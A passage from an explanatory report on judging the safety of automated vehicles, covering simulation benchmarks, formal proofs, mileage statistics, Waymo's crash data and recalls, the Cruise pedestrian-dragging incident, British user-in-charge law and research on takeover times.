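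The simulator gave sign information directly to the planners that could use it, so the test doesn't show whether a camera would have read the signs correctly. Most scenarios involve only one rule, so they don't show what a planner does when two rules conflict. Scenario tests also can't cover situations that nobody anticipated.

### Why replaying a recorded drive can mislead

TrafficSignBench is a closed-loop test, in which the simulator moves the car as the planner directs, so each action changes the next situation. Open-loop testing takes fewer resources. The software receives a recording of a real drive and proposes a path at each moment, but its proposals don't affect the recording. The tester typically measures how far each proposed path is from the one the human driver took. The test of the Highway Code model in the previous section was open-loop.

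If the software steers one degree too far to the left at 10 m/s, after four seconds the car will be 70 centimetres out of position and will have to recover from a place the human driver never was. In an open-loop test, the next image still comes from the human's position, so the error never builds up. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that such tests cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or the ability to recover. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that they can also penalise good driving. If the human drove round a puddle, slowing down and driving through it counts as an error.

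*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for planners tested both open-loop and closed-loop. Among seven planners, the one whose paths were closest to the human's, with an error of 0.73 metres, came second to last in the closed-loop test. The planner that came first had an error of 0.92 metres. The paper gives a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with better driving. Recalculating it from the seven pairs of results in the paper gives about −0.14. With so few planners, either correlation could be due to chance.

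A newer open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, scores a four-second path on safety, progress and comfort instead of how closely it matches the human driver's path. Its ranking of eight planners correlated at 0.90 with their closed-loop ranking. But the planner SafeDrive, which had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, dropped from third place to fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution. A car that is slightly slow for four seconds loses few points, but over a whole route it may miss a green light, wait through the red and run out of time.

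NAVSIM can also be too lenient, because the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the planner does. If the planner cuts in front of a lorry, the lorry carries on as before, whereas a real driver might brake or swerve. A recording also fixes how far the car travels, so replay could not have shown a difference that *WorkIng* (2026), a study of motorway roadworks, found in closed loop. Two planners had almost the same overall score, but one got further by driving more aggressively and the other committed proportionally fewer infractions.

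Closed-loop results come from a simulator, so they predict behaviour on a real street only as far as the simulated drivers, sensors and brakes resemble real ones. The results also vary by chance, and Wang and colleagues put the variation between runs of the same planner at about five points on a 100-point scale.

### What a formal proof covers

A proof can cover every situation that a mathematical model allows, whereas a test covers only a sample of situations. To prove that a vehicle follows traffic rules, researchers often write the rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "the car never enters the junction while the light is red". They then try to show that the statement is true for every sequence of events in the model. According to Harper and colleagues, this requires a formal model of each lane and lane marking.

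The proof behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, described earlier, shows that a car following the model's rules will not hit the car in front. It assumes that the rear car has exact values for the gap and both speeds, and that its brakes work as well as the designer expected. A real car has only sensor estimates of the gap and the other car's speed.

With the values used earlier, two cars travelling at 50 km/h need a gap of about 23 metres. Suppose the front car is travelling at 40 km/h but the rear car's sensors measure its speed as 50. The gap should be 27 metres, because the slower car can stop in a shorter distance, but the software treats 23 as safe. If the front car then brakes at the model's maximum rate, and the rear car responds with the model's longest reaction time and gentlest braking, they collide at about 21 km/h. This doesn't disprove the theorem, which assumes that the measured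 speed is correct.

If perception misses the front car, the software applies no safe distance. Ice can also make the braking assumption false. A developer can add a margin, for instance by assuming the front car is going 10 km/h slower than the sensors report. The guarantee then holds unless the error exceeds that margin, and only testing can establish how often it does.

Even with perfect sensors, the proof rules out only one kind of collision. It doesn't establish whether the car will brake, change lanes or turn off. Proving anything similar about a learned policy is much harder, because the policy's behaviour depends on very many parameters. A simpler program that checks the policy's output is easier to prove things about.

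### How many miles are enough

Testing on real roads avoids the simplifications of a model, but the worst events are rare. Suppose deaths occur at random at a constant rate of *λ* per mile. The chance of seeing none in *n* miles is *e*<sup>−*λn*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *λ* is the rate that makes this chance 5%. Solving *e*<sup>−*λn*</sup> = 0.05 gives *λn* ≈ 3, so after *n* miles without a death the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

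*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applied this to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate shows that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars running day and night at 25 mph about 12.5 years. A single death during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/*n* and the required distance to 435 million miles. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths.

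Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove the safety of their vehicles this way before releasing them. A new company still can't, but Waymo has since covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, including 50 million between its last two reports, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). This doesn't establish a lower death rate, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistical comparison of deaths. *Data*, an article from a Tucson news site, describes a fatal crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell, and was hit by another car. The automated system may have done nothing wrong, but the crash still belongs in a comparison because human death rates also include crashes in which the driver was not to blame.

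Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its software in the place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, although many fatal crashes begin with speeding or drunk driving, which software avoids easily. The method also leaves out crashes that only software would cause.

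### What a software update changes

The 3/*n* formula assumes a constant rate, which a software update may change. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the evidence for a reliability claim to come from the software version the claim is about. It says that carrying over data from earlier versions is probably infeasible for machine-learned components, because their workings are too hard to explain.

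Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles without a death, installs an update, and drives another 50 million without one. If the update made no difference to safety, the upper bound on the death rate is 3/250 million, or 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If only the miles since the update count, the bound is 6 per 100 million, more than five times the human rate. If every update reset the count this way, a fleet of Waymo's size that updated its software every three months could never get the bound much below 6.

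When an update changes little, discarding all the old evidence seems excessive. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) develops a compromise called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states a partial belief about how the old and new failure rates compare, such as 90% confidence that the update has not made the car worse, and then derives the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with that belief and the miles driven. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies the same approach to a car that stays in one city while the seasons change. The approach can greatly reduce the new mileage required, but the initial belief needs evidence too, presumably from simulation and inspection of the change.

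Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because dividing them by release would leave too few for statistical comparison. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's effect on safety so far, but the pooled data is weaker evidence about a version released last week.

### Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes

Injuries are common enough to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Figures Waymo published in September 2026 cover driving through June in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and the total distance people drove on similar roads in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, and raises it for injuries to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault.

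| Crashes with any injury | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| All types | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the overall reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury, but this figure is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. By a rough calculation, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

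The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) used crash reports from 2021 to 2024, excluding duplicates and incidents too minor for a person to have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

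IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes overall, which is close to Waymo's figure, but the results differed by city. For all police-reportable crashes, Waymo's rate was only 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90% fewer injury crashes. The two studies cover different periods and kinds of crash, and Waymo's weighting towards busier districts probably raises its benchmark. Still, such a wide gap is a reason not to rely on a single city's percentage.

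Critics cited by Infobae say the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Emergency braking seems unlikely to explain 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions, since it mainly prevents a car from hitting the one ahead. Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which found 90% fewer injury claims than for recent models driven by people. Comparing against recent models addresses the objection about old cars, but not the one about distracted drivers. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers.

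Another objection is that an empty car has nobody inside to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. However, crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed also fell by 82%, and Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard.

IIHS president David Harkey considers the federal data inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and Waymo was the only company in the study that published its driverless mileage. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate crash rates for the others.

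### Why the average doesn't predict a particular scene

At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a fleet that drives 50 million miles next quarter would have about 34 on average. If nothing important changes, chance alone would rarely push the number below 22 or above 45. This forecast is useful to an insurer, but it doesn't help a parent who wants to know whether the car will slow down outside a school.

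A rare weakness may barely change the average. If the software always caused an injury in a situation that a car meets once in 10 million miles, this would add 27 crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. The overall reduction would fall only from 82% to just under 80%. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has similarly argued that aggregate dashboards can understate unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

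Crash counts may also be a poor way to predict what a vehicle will do. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. *Data* reports that federal records showed no Waymo crash at a freeway construction site in Phoenix. Waymo therefore had reason to doubt how its cars behaved in a place where they had no recorded crashes. Some of its recalls also concerned particular situations.

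The average is even less informative about places the fleet hasn't been. Analysts caution that Waymo's data come only from pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026), and Waymo says its current cities have no appreciable snow.

A better prediction would apply the same statistics to the specific scene. If a car meets 300 school crossings with a child waiting and gives way at every one, the 3/*n* rule gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%, provided later crossings are similar. This takes far fewer miles than estimating a death rate, but it requires counting encounters as well as crashes. Outsiders could count encounters by filming a crossing, and the company could do it much faster from its own recordings.

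### Monitoring the car as it drives

The checks that Harper and colleagues wrote for simulation can also run inside a moving car, using live sensor readings instead of simulated positions. Such a runtime monitor may only record violations for later investigation, or it may be able to stop a manoeuvre. It can predict only a few seconds ahead, but unlike a crash rate, its predictions apply to a particular car in a particular scene.

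Whether a monitor can act in time depends on the rule. It can measure the distance to an oncoming vehicle before the car crosses the line and block the manoeuvre. But if a car signals that it will leave the motorway and then doesn't, the monitor can detect the false signal only afterwards.

A monitor that uses the same perception data as the planner will be misled by the same errors. If perception misses an oncoming motorcycle, both will treat the lane as clear. Giving the monitor separate sensors helps, as long as rain or glare doesn't blind both sets at once. Monitors can also raise false alarms. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so if one check in 100,000 wrongly triggers the brakes, the car will brake unnecessarily about every three hours. Requiring several alarms in a row before braking reduces false alarms but delays the response to a real danger.

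### How well people can anticipate the car

Passengers and other road users have to predict what the car will do from its speed, position and signals. The draft British principles require predictable behaviour. Harper and colleagues' motorway check covers part of this requirement. It measures whether the car signalled in good time and then did what it had signalled, but not whether anyone noticed or understood the signal. Even a cautious action can mislead people, as in Wongpiromsarn's example of a pedestrian who takes a slowing car as an invitation to cross.

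In Waymo's crash figures, rear-end injury crashes fell by 48%, much less than other types. One reason may be that drivers behind a Waymo don't expect it to brake when it does. But even a predictable car can do little to avoid being hit from behind, and the category also includes crashes in which the Waymo hit the car ahead. To test the explanation, researchers could compare how often drivers run into the back of robotaxis and of ordinary cars that brake equally hard in similar traffic.

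Regular passengers can learn how a car tends to drive, though a software update may suddenly change that. Researchers could test this directly by showing people videos that stop a second before a manoeuvre and asking what the car will do next. They should ask the same viewers about human-driven cars at the same junctions, since people often misjudge other drivers too.

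## Cases in which vehicles did not do what they should

Despite their low rate of injury crashes, Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses, into flood water and into closed freeway lanes. The correct behavior in these cases is fairly clear, unlike in the Santa Monica collision, where the right approach speed is open to dispute.

### Where a requirement can get lost

Some failures begin in the specification, before anyone writes the software. In *Mind the Gaps* (2019), Burton, Habli and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification requires. They consider a complete specification for city driving impossible because streets are too varied and keep changing. Training a neural network doesn't remove the difficulty, since the developer must then show that the network learned the intended behavior.

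A system with a good specification can also fail in use. Burton and colleagues describe software that rates an object as 83% likely to be a pedestrian in one video frame and 26% likely in the next, although a person would see no difference between the frames. In *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour*, Gadd adds failures caused by lens flare, places that look alike and scenes unlike the training data.

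A requirement can therefore get lost in at least five places:

1. Nobody specified the right behaviour for the situation.
2. Somebody specified it wrongly.
3. The vehicle misperceived the situation.
4. The vehicle gave priority to the wrong requirement.
5. The developer's fix for an earlier failure didn't work.

A car that drives past a stopped school bus could be an example of any of these. Its developer may have overlooked school buses, or written a rule that requires the car to stop but not wait. The cameras may have missed the flashing lights. The car may have moved off to avoid blocking traffic, or an update meant to keep it from doing so may have been faulty. An onlooker would see much the same manoeuvre in each case, so finding the cause requires information from the developer.

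In the United States, much of that information comes from recall filings, which the manufacturer writes and NHTSA publishes. Waymo can fix recalled robotaxis without bringing them to a garage, because it owns its whole driverless fleet and can update the software remotely, sometimes before it files the recall. In its filings on school buses, flooding and freeway construction, Waymo left the space for the cause of the defect blank, though two of the three contain a partial explanation elsewhere.

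### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until it finishes loading or unloading. Atlanta's public schools recorded six cases between May and 11 November 2025 in which Waymo cars drove past such a bus, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

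NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a case on 22 September in which a Waymo car approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. The car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and along the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. It thought similar earlier incidents were likely because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week.

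The Austin school district reported another 19 cases. In one, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo declined, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

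Waymo installed new software across the fleet between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Waymo designs its cars to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", which include public and school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes wrongly calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the way.

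The car ranked keeping out of the way above waiting for the bus, but this caused a failure only because the car also wrongly predicted that it was in the way. The feature for keeping out of the way was older than the August release, so the faulty ranking was probably older too and made little difference until the predictions changed. If waiting for the bus had ranked first, the car would have stayed where it was despite the wrong prediction. The November update ranked waiting first. That seems the right repair, because any prediction software will sometimes be wrong.

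However, the explanation doesn't cover every case. The August release can't have caused the Atlanta violations that began in May. Waymo connected 12 citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November, whereas the two school districts had reported 25 violations. Some of the other 13 may have led to no citation, but some probably had another cause. Even the best-documented case is uncertain. In the filing, the first known event was on 22 September, the day of the Atlanta manoeuvre, and the car slowed to 5 mph and went on. NHTSA describes a car that stopped, so these may be different events.

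### Whether the school-bus fix worked

KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) quotes a statement from Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, that the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. Waymo's safety board also looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall. Comparing the cars with human drivers is relevant to risk, but not to whether the cars obeyed the law.

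Two more violations occurred in Austin, on 12 and 14 January 2026, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, has not yet determined their cause.

In November 2026 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles to check whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was fully in place, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. According to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, the company also said it would answer the agency's questions and welcomed more discussion of how recalls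 should work for software that can change over time.

The incident rate could have fallen a good deal after the fix, even though most incidents came after it. The fix had been in place for almost a year, while only two months passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the update.

Waymo's reply is evidence that its cars improved. In the autumn of 2025 they were committing about 1.5 violations a week in Austin, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. At that rate, they would have committed about 30 more in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and the query. Waymo is unlikely to have avoided citations in that time by luck, provided the district was still looking for violations as carefully and the cars were still encountering as many buses. But the reply implies that citations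 continued for about four months after the fix.

In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, and asked for a short explanation of how the software made its decisions in each violation. The public record has counts of violations but not of encounters, so outsiders can't calculate how often the cars failed before and after the update.

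The November update evidently didn't stop all violations, but it may still have kept waiting cars from moving off to clear the way, as Waymo designed it to. On 12 January, for example, the car went past the bus after a remote agent wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA's query is meant to "identify the causes" of the later incidents. Until NHTSA identifies them, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the original defect remained or the cars had different ones.

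### Flood water on a fast road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a San Antonio road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The recall that followed covered 3,791 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars with the defect "may slow but not stop" when they detect such water on faster roads.

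The car detected the water. Slowing down and driving through is a reasonable response to a puddle, and Waymo may have specified the same response for floods. The car may also have underestimated the depth, which is hard to judge from the surface. Or the software may have treated the risk of being hit from behind after stopping on a fast road as greater than the risk of driving through the water. That would explain why the defect is limited to faster roads, but the filing doesn't give enough detail to tell whether the specification, the perception or the priorities were wrong.

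Waymo restricted its operations the same day, using weather controls and changes to the cars' maps to keep them away from fast roads that might flood. This makes a repeat less likely but may not change what a car would do if it came to a flooded road. NHTSA accepted the restriction as an interim remedy and asked for a description of the final one, which Waymo was still developing when it filed in May.

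### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo recalled its cars twice in 2026 for driving into closed parts of freeways. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars dealt with closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

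The first recall, in June, covered 3,871 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs, so misperception is a fair diagnosis there. The closures were planned, so better map data might have kept the cars out even if the cameras missed the signs. For the Bay Area, Waymo says the software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The software needs different priorities if the cars saw the cones and drove between them to avoid something else, but better perception if they missed the cones. The filing doesn't specify the other hazards.

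Waymo's update improved the recognition of construction zones, raised their priority over other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also arranged for more remote assistance. Making these changes together was prudent, but even complete success wouldn't have shown which fault had been responsible. Freeway service resumed on 25 June.

Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to the filing for the second recall, reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November Waymo made another update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars drove into lanes coned off for construction, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Shortly afterwards, a Waymo tried to get round a California Highway Patrol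 car that was deliberately holding back traffic, and briefly drove on the shoulder.

The California DMV then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called their freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and cited repeated incursions into active construction zones. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* mentions three such incursions in Burlingame. Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed the second recall, of 4,488 vehicles, on 19 November. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, and at the end of November it was still working on a remedy.

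Cars that had received the June fix still drove into closed lanes, so the fix did not remove the danger to road workers. The reported totals can't show whether it made these incidents less frequent. The June filing lists 13 incidents over 38 days in the spring, and the second recall lists 11 over 40 days in the autumn. But the fleet had grown, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. A fair comparison would require the number of freeway miles the cars drove or of closures they passed.

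It is also unclear whether the autumn incidents had the same cause. The official description that Wilkins quotes, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid", again covers both perception and the choice of manoeuvre. The attempt to pass the patrol car may have been a separate problem. The software may have treated a police car deliberately slowing traffic as an ordinary slow vehicle, but none of the published accounts gives a cause. Taking the cars off freeways works whatever the cause was.

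### An officer hidden from view

Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, also for 4,488 vehicles, over how its cars behave at junctions where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision on 8 May 2026. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a brief and rather mocking summary of the filing, gives the most detailed account. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer for a moment. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* also reports that the car had followed the officer's directions before something blocked its view.

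The car detected the officer and obeyed, but didn't stay stopped. The correct requirement was to wait after the officer signalled "stop" until the officer signalled "go". If Waymo's software required the car to wait only while it could detect a stop signal, the specification was wrong. The specification could also have been right, and the software could have lost the instruction when it stopped detecting the officer. Either error would produce the same collision, and the published accounts don't show which one occurred.

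A rule to wait for an officer's "go" signal would need an exception for when the officer leaves and the traffic lights apply again. Someone has to decide how long the car should wait and what counts as evidence that the officer has left. AutoSpies reports that NHTSA and Waymo had been discussing how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control, which partly explains why the recall came six months after the crash. Waymo sent out an update between mid-September and 6 November.

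### Cruise and the pedestrian under the car

The best-known failure of a robotaxi involved Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that was then Waymo's main American rival. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph. She was seriously injured.

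Cruise's lawyers commissioned a technical analysis from the engineering firm Exponent and published it in January 2024. It found that the software had misread the impact as a collision with the side of the car. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after some minor collisions so that they wouldn't block traffic, and the software applied that routine. One of the car's cameras had a view of the woman's legs, but the software didn't correctly identify or track them. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

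The immediate failure was that the software misjudged the impact, but the specification was also weak. Pulling over is normally a good way to reach a minimal risk condition. After a collision with a person, it is safe only if the person is clear of the car, and the routine evidently let the car move without establishing that. A requirement to stay still whenever a pedestrian might be underneath would have protected her despite the software's error. This diagnosis is firmer than most diagnoses of failures in Waymo's cars because Exponent had access to the car's data and Exponent's findings are public.

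California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, giving as one reason that Cruise had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations everywhere. In November it recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay stopped after a collision like this one. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned the same month. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had returned to driverless service.

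## Who is in control when a person sits in the driver's seat

The failures in the previous section involved driverless cars. Most cars that can steer themselves still have someone in the driver's seat, and after a crash people argue about whether the person or the car was in control. Both sides can be right, because "control" can mean at least four powers:

- issuing the commands that steer, accelerate and brake the car
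- overriding the other party's commands
- setting the goal, such as the destination or cruising speed
- demanding that the other party act

The person and the car can have different powers at the same time. The table compares driver assistance with a Level 3 system, which does all the driving until it issues a takeover request.

| Power | Driver assistance | Level 3 system |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing commands | Mostly the car, though the person can add to them | The car, until the person takes over |
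| Overriding | The person at any time, and the car in some emergencies | The person at any time, and the car in some emergencies |
| Setting the goal | The person | The person, within the system's operational design domain |
| Demanding action | The car can demand attention, and the person can ask for a lane change | The car can demand that the person drive |

A person can override driver assistance and a Level 3 system in almost the same ways, but their job is very different. Someone using driver assistance may issue no commands for an hour but must watch the road the whole time, ready to override the car. With a Level 3 system, they have the same pedals and steering wheel but don't have to look for reasons to use them.

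Cars can also override their drivers, as automatic emergency braking has done for years. Tesla is extending the idea. *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), from the enthusiast site Teslarati, describes Automatic Collision Evasion, a feature that lets the driving software intervene while a person is driving manually.

### Monitoring the driver

Driver assistance depends on a person who is ready to override it, so many cars check that the driver is paying attention. Some measure the small forces that hands apply to the steering wheel. Others use a driver-facing camera and software to estimate where the driver is looking. If the driver looks away for too long, the car typically displays a warning, then sounds an alarm, and may eventually slow to a stop. Some manufacturers also temporarily disable the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings.

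These checks measure posture and gaze, which are only proxies for attention. A driver can look straight ahead while thinking about something else, and a hand resting on the steering wheel can be enough to pass the sensor check.

A warning to take control is also useless if it comes too late. NHTSA is investigating Tesla's driver-assistance feature, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), after crashes in which it failed to alert drivers to take control in fog and other poor visibility, according to AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla’s self-driving feature wasn’t to blame in crash* (2026). The investigation could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles. Drivers are supposed to notice fog for themselves, but if the car usually warns them, they may learn to wait for the warning. The feature's name may also mislead them. Tesla added "(Supervised)" after complaints from regulators and experts, and now calls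 the feature "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, as Salisbury (2026) reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*.

### Britain's user-in-charge

British law uses the term "user-in-charge" for the person in the driver's seat while the car drives itself. *Part 2 Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the part of the Automated Vehicles Act on drivers' offences, defines a user-in-charge as someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but isn't controlling it, while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines control as control of the vehicle's motion, so choosing the destination doesn't count.

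*Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, the government's December 2025 call for evidence, sets out the user-in-charge's duties. The user-in-charge must stay awake and in the driving seat, hold a licence and be within the limits for alcohol and drugs. They may take their eyes off the road and use the car's built-in screen, which switches off when they have to take over driving. They must not use a mobile phone, presumably because the car can't switch it off.

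The Act calls a takeover request a "transition demand". The user-in-charge must take control within a set period, during which the car must keep driving safely and legally. The car must signal again when the period ends and deal safely with a person who hasn't responded. The UN's existing rules for automated lane keeping set a minimum of ten seconds, after which the car must stop safely. Britain hasn't chosen a figure, and the draft of the broader UN regulation left manufacturers to justify their own.

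While the feature is driving, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. For example, they commit no offence if the car runs a red light. They remain responsible for other things, such as tolls, and for where the car is parked if they choose to leave it there. The immunity also covers the consequences of something the car did before handing over control, unless the person then drives worse than a careful and competent driver would.

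The immunity normally ends with the transition period, even if the person hasn't touched the wheel. Someone who sleeps through the demand can therefore become responsible for driving they aren't doing. An exception applies if the offence results from the car failing to deal safely with their lack of response. This seems a reasonable compromise, since a person could otherwise avoid responsibility by ignoring the demand, but it makes the exact time of the demand very important. Anyone who claims the immunity must normally prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the period had not ended, which few people could do without the car's records.

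Much of this is not yet in force. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. The draft safety principles described earlier don't cover handing control back to a person, and techUK expects a consultation on the rest of the framework around the turn of the year.

### How long people take to resume driving

In most experiments, ten seconds is enough for most people to take over driving when the system asks. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on takeovers. It measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake beyond 10% of its travel. It cites a 2019 meta-analysis of 520 cases in which mean takeover times averaged 2.72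 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Circumstances account for some of this range. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Those drivers were probably trained testers who were already watching the road, so their average is weak evidence of how quickly someone watching a film would take over.

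The average time people need to take over is a poor guide to how much warning to give them, because a minority take much longer. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology in which participants did a memory task while the simulated car drove at 100 km/h. Each participant took control nine times, and the request to do so came seven seconds before the car would reach a collision on the road ahead.

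At that speed, the car travels 194 metres in seven seconds. Suppose it doesn't slow down until the driver acts, and the driver then brakes to a stop in the same lane. A driver who responds after the average 2.72 seconds has 119 metres left and needs to brake at about 3.2 m/s², only slightly harder than comfortable braking. One who takes five seconds has to brake at about 7 m/s², close to an emergency stop. A driver who takes six seconds, little more than twice the average, can't stop in time, because that would require braking at 14 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide on any road.

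More warning generally helps. Drivers given very little time respond fast but tend to overreact, so a short takeover time isn't necessarily a good result. Too much warning can also be harmful, because drivers may dismiss an early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that the car predict how long each driver will need and add a margin. But slowness may be hardest to predict in the drivers who most need extra time.

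### The seconds after a takeover

Drivers who use driver assistance often take over without being asked to. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 such switches to manual driving from 364 drivers on real roads. Each switch has a clip covering the ten seconds before and after the system disengaged. The cars carried equipment running openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, which was driving in about a third of the clips and recording the car's factory system in the others. The researchers removed planned turns, lane changes and stops at junctions, which left 6,206 takeovers.

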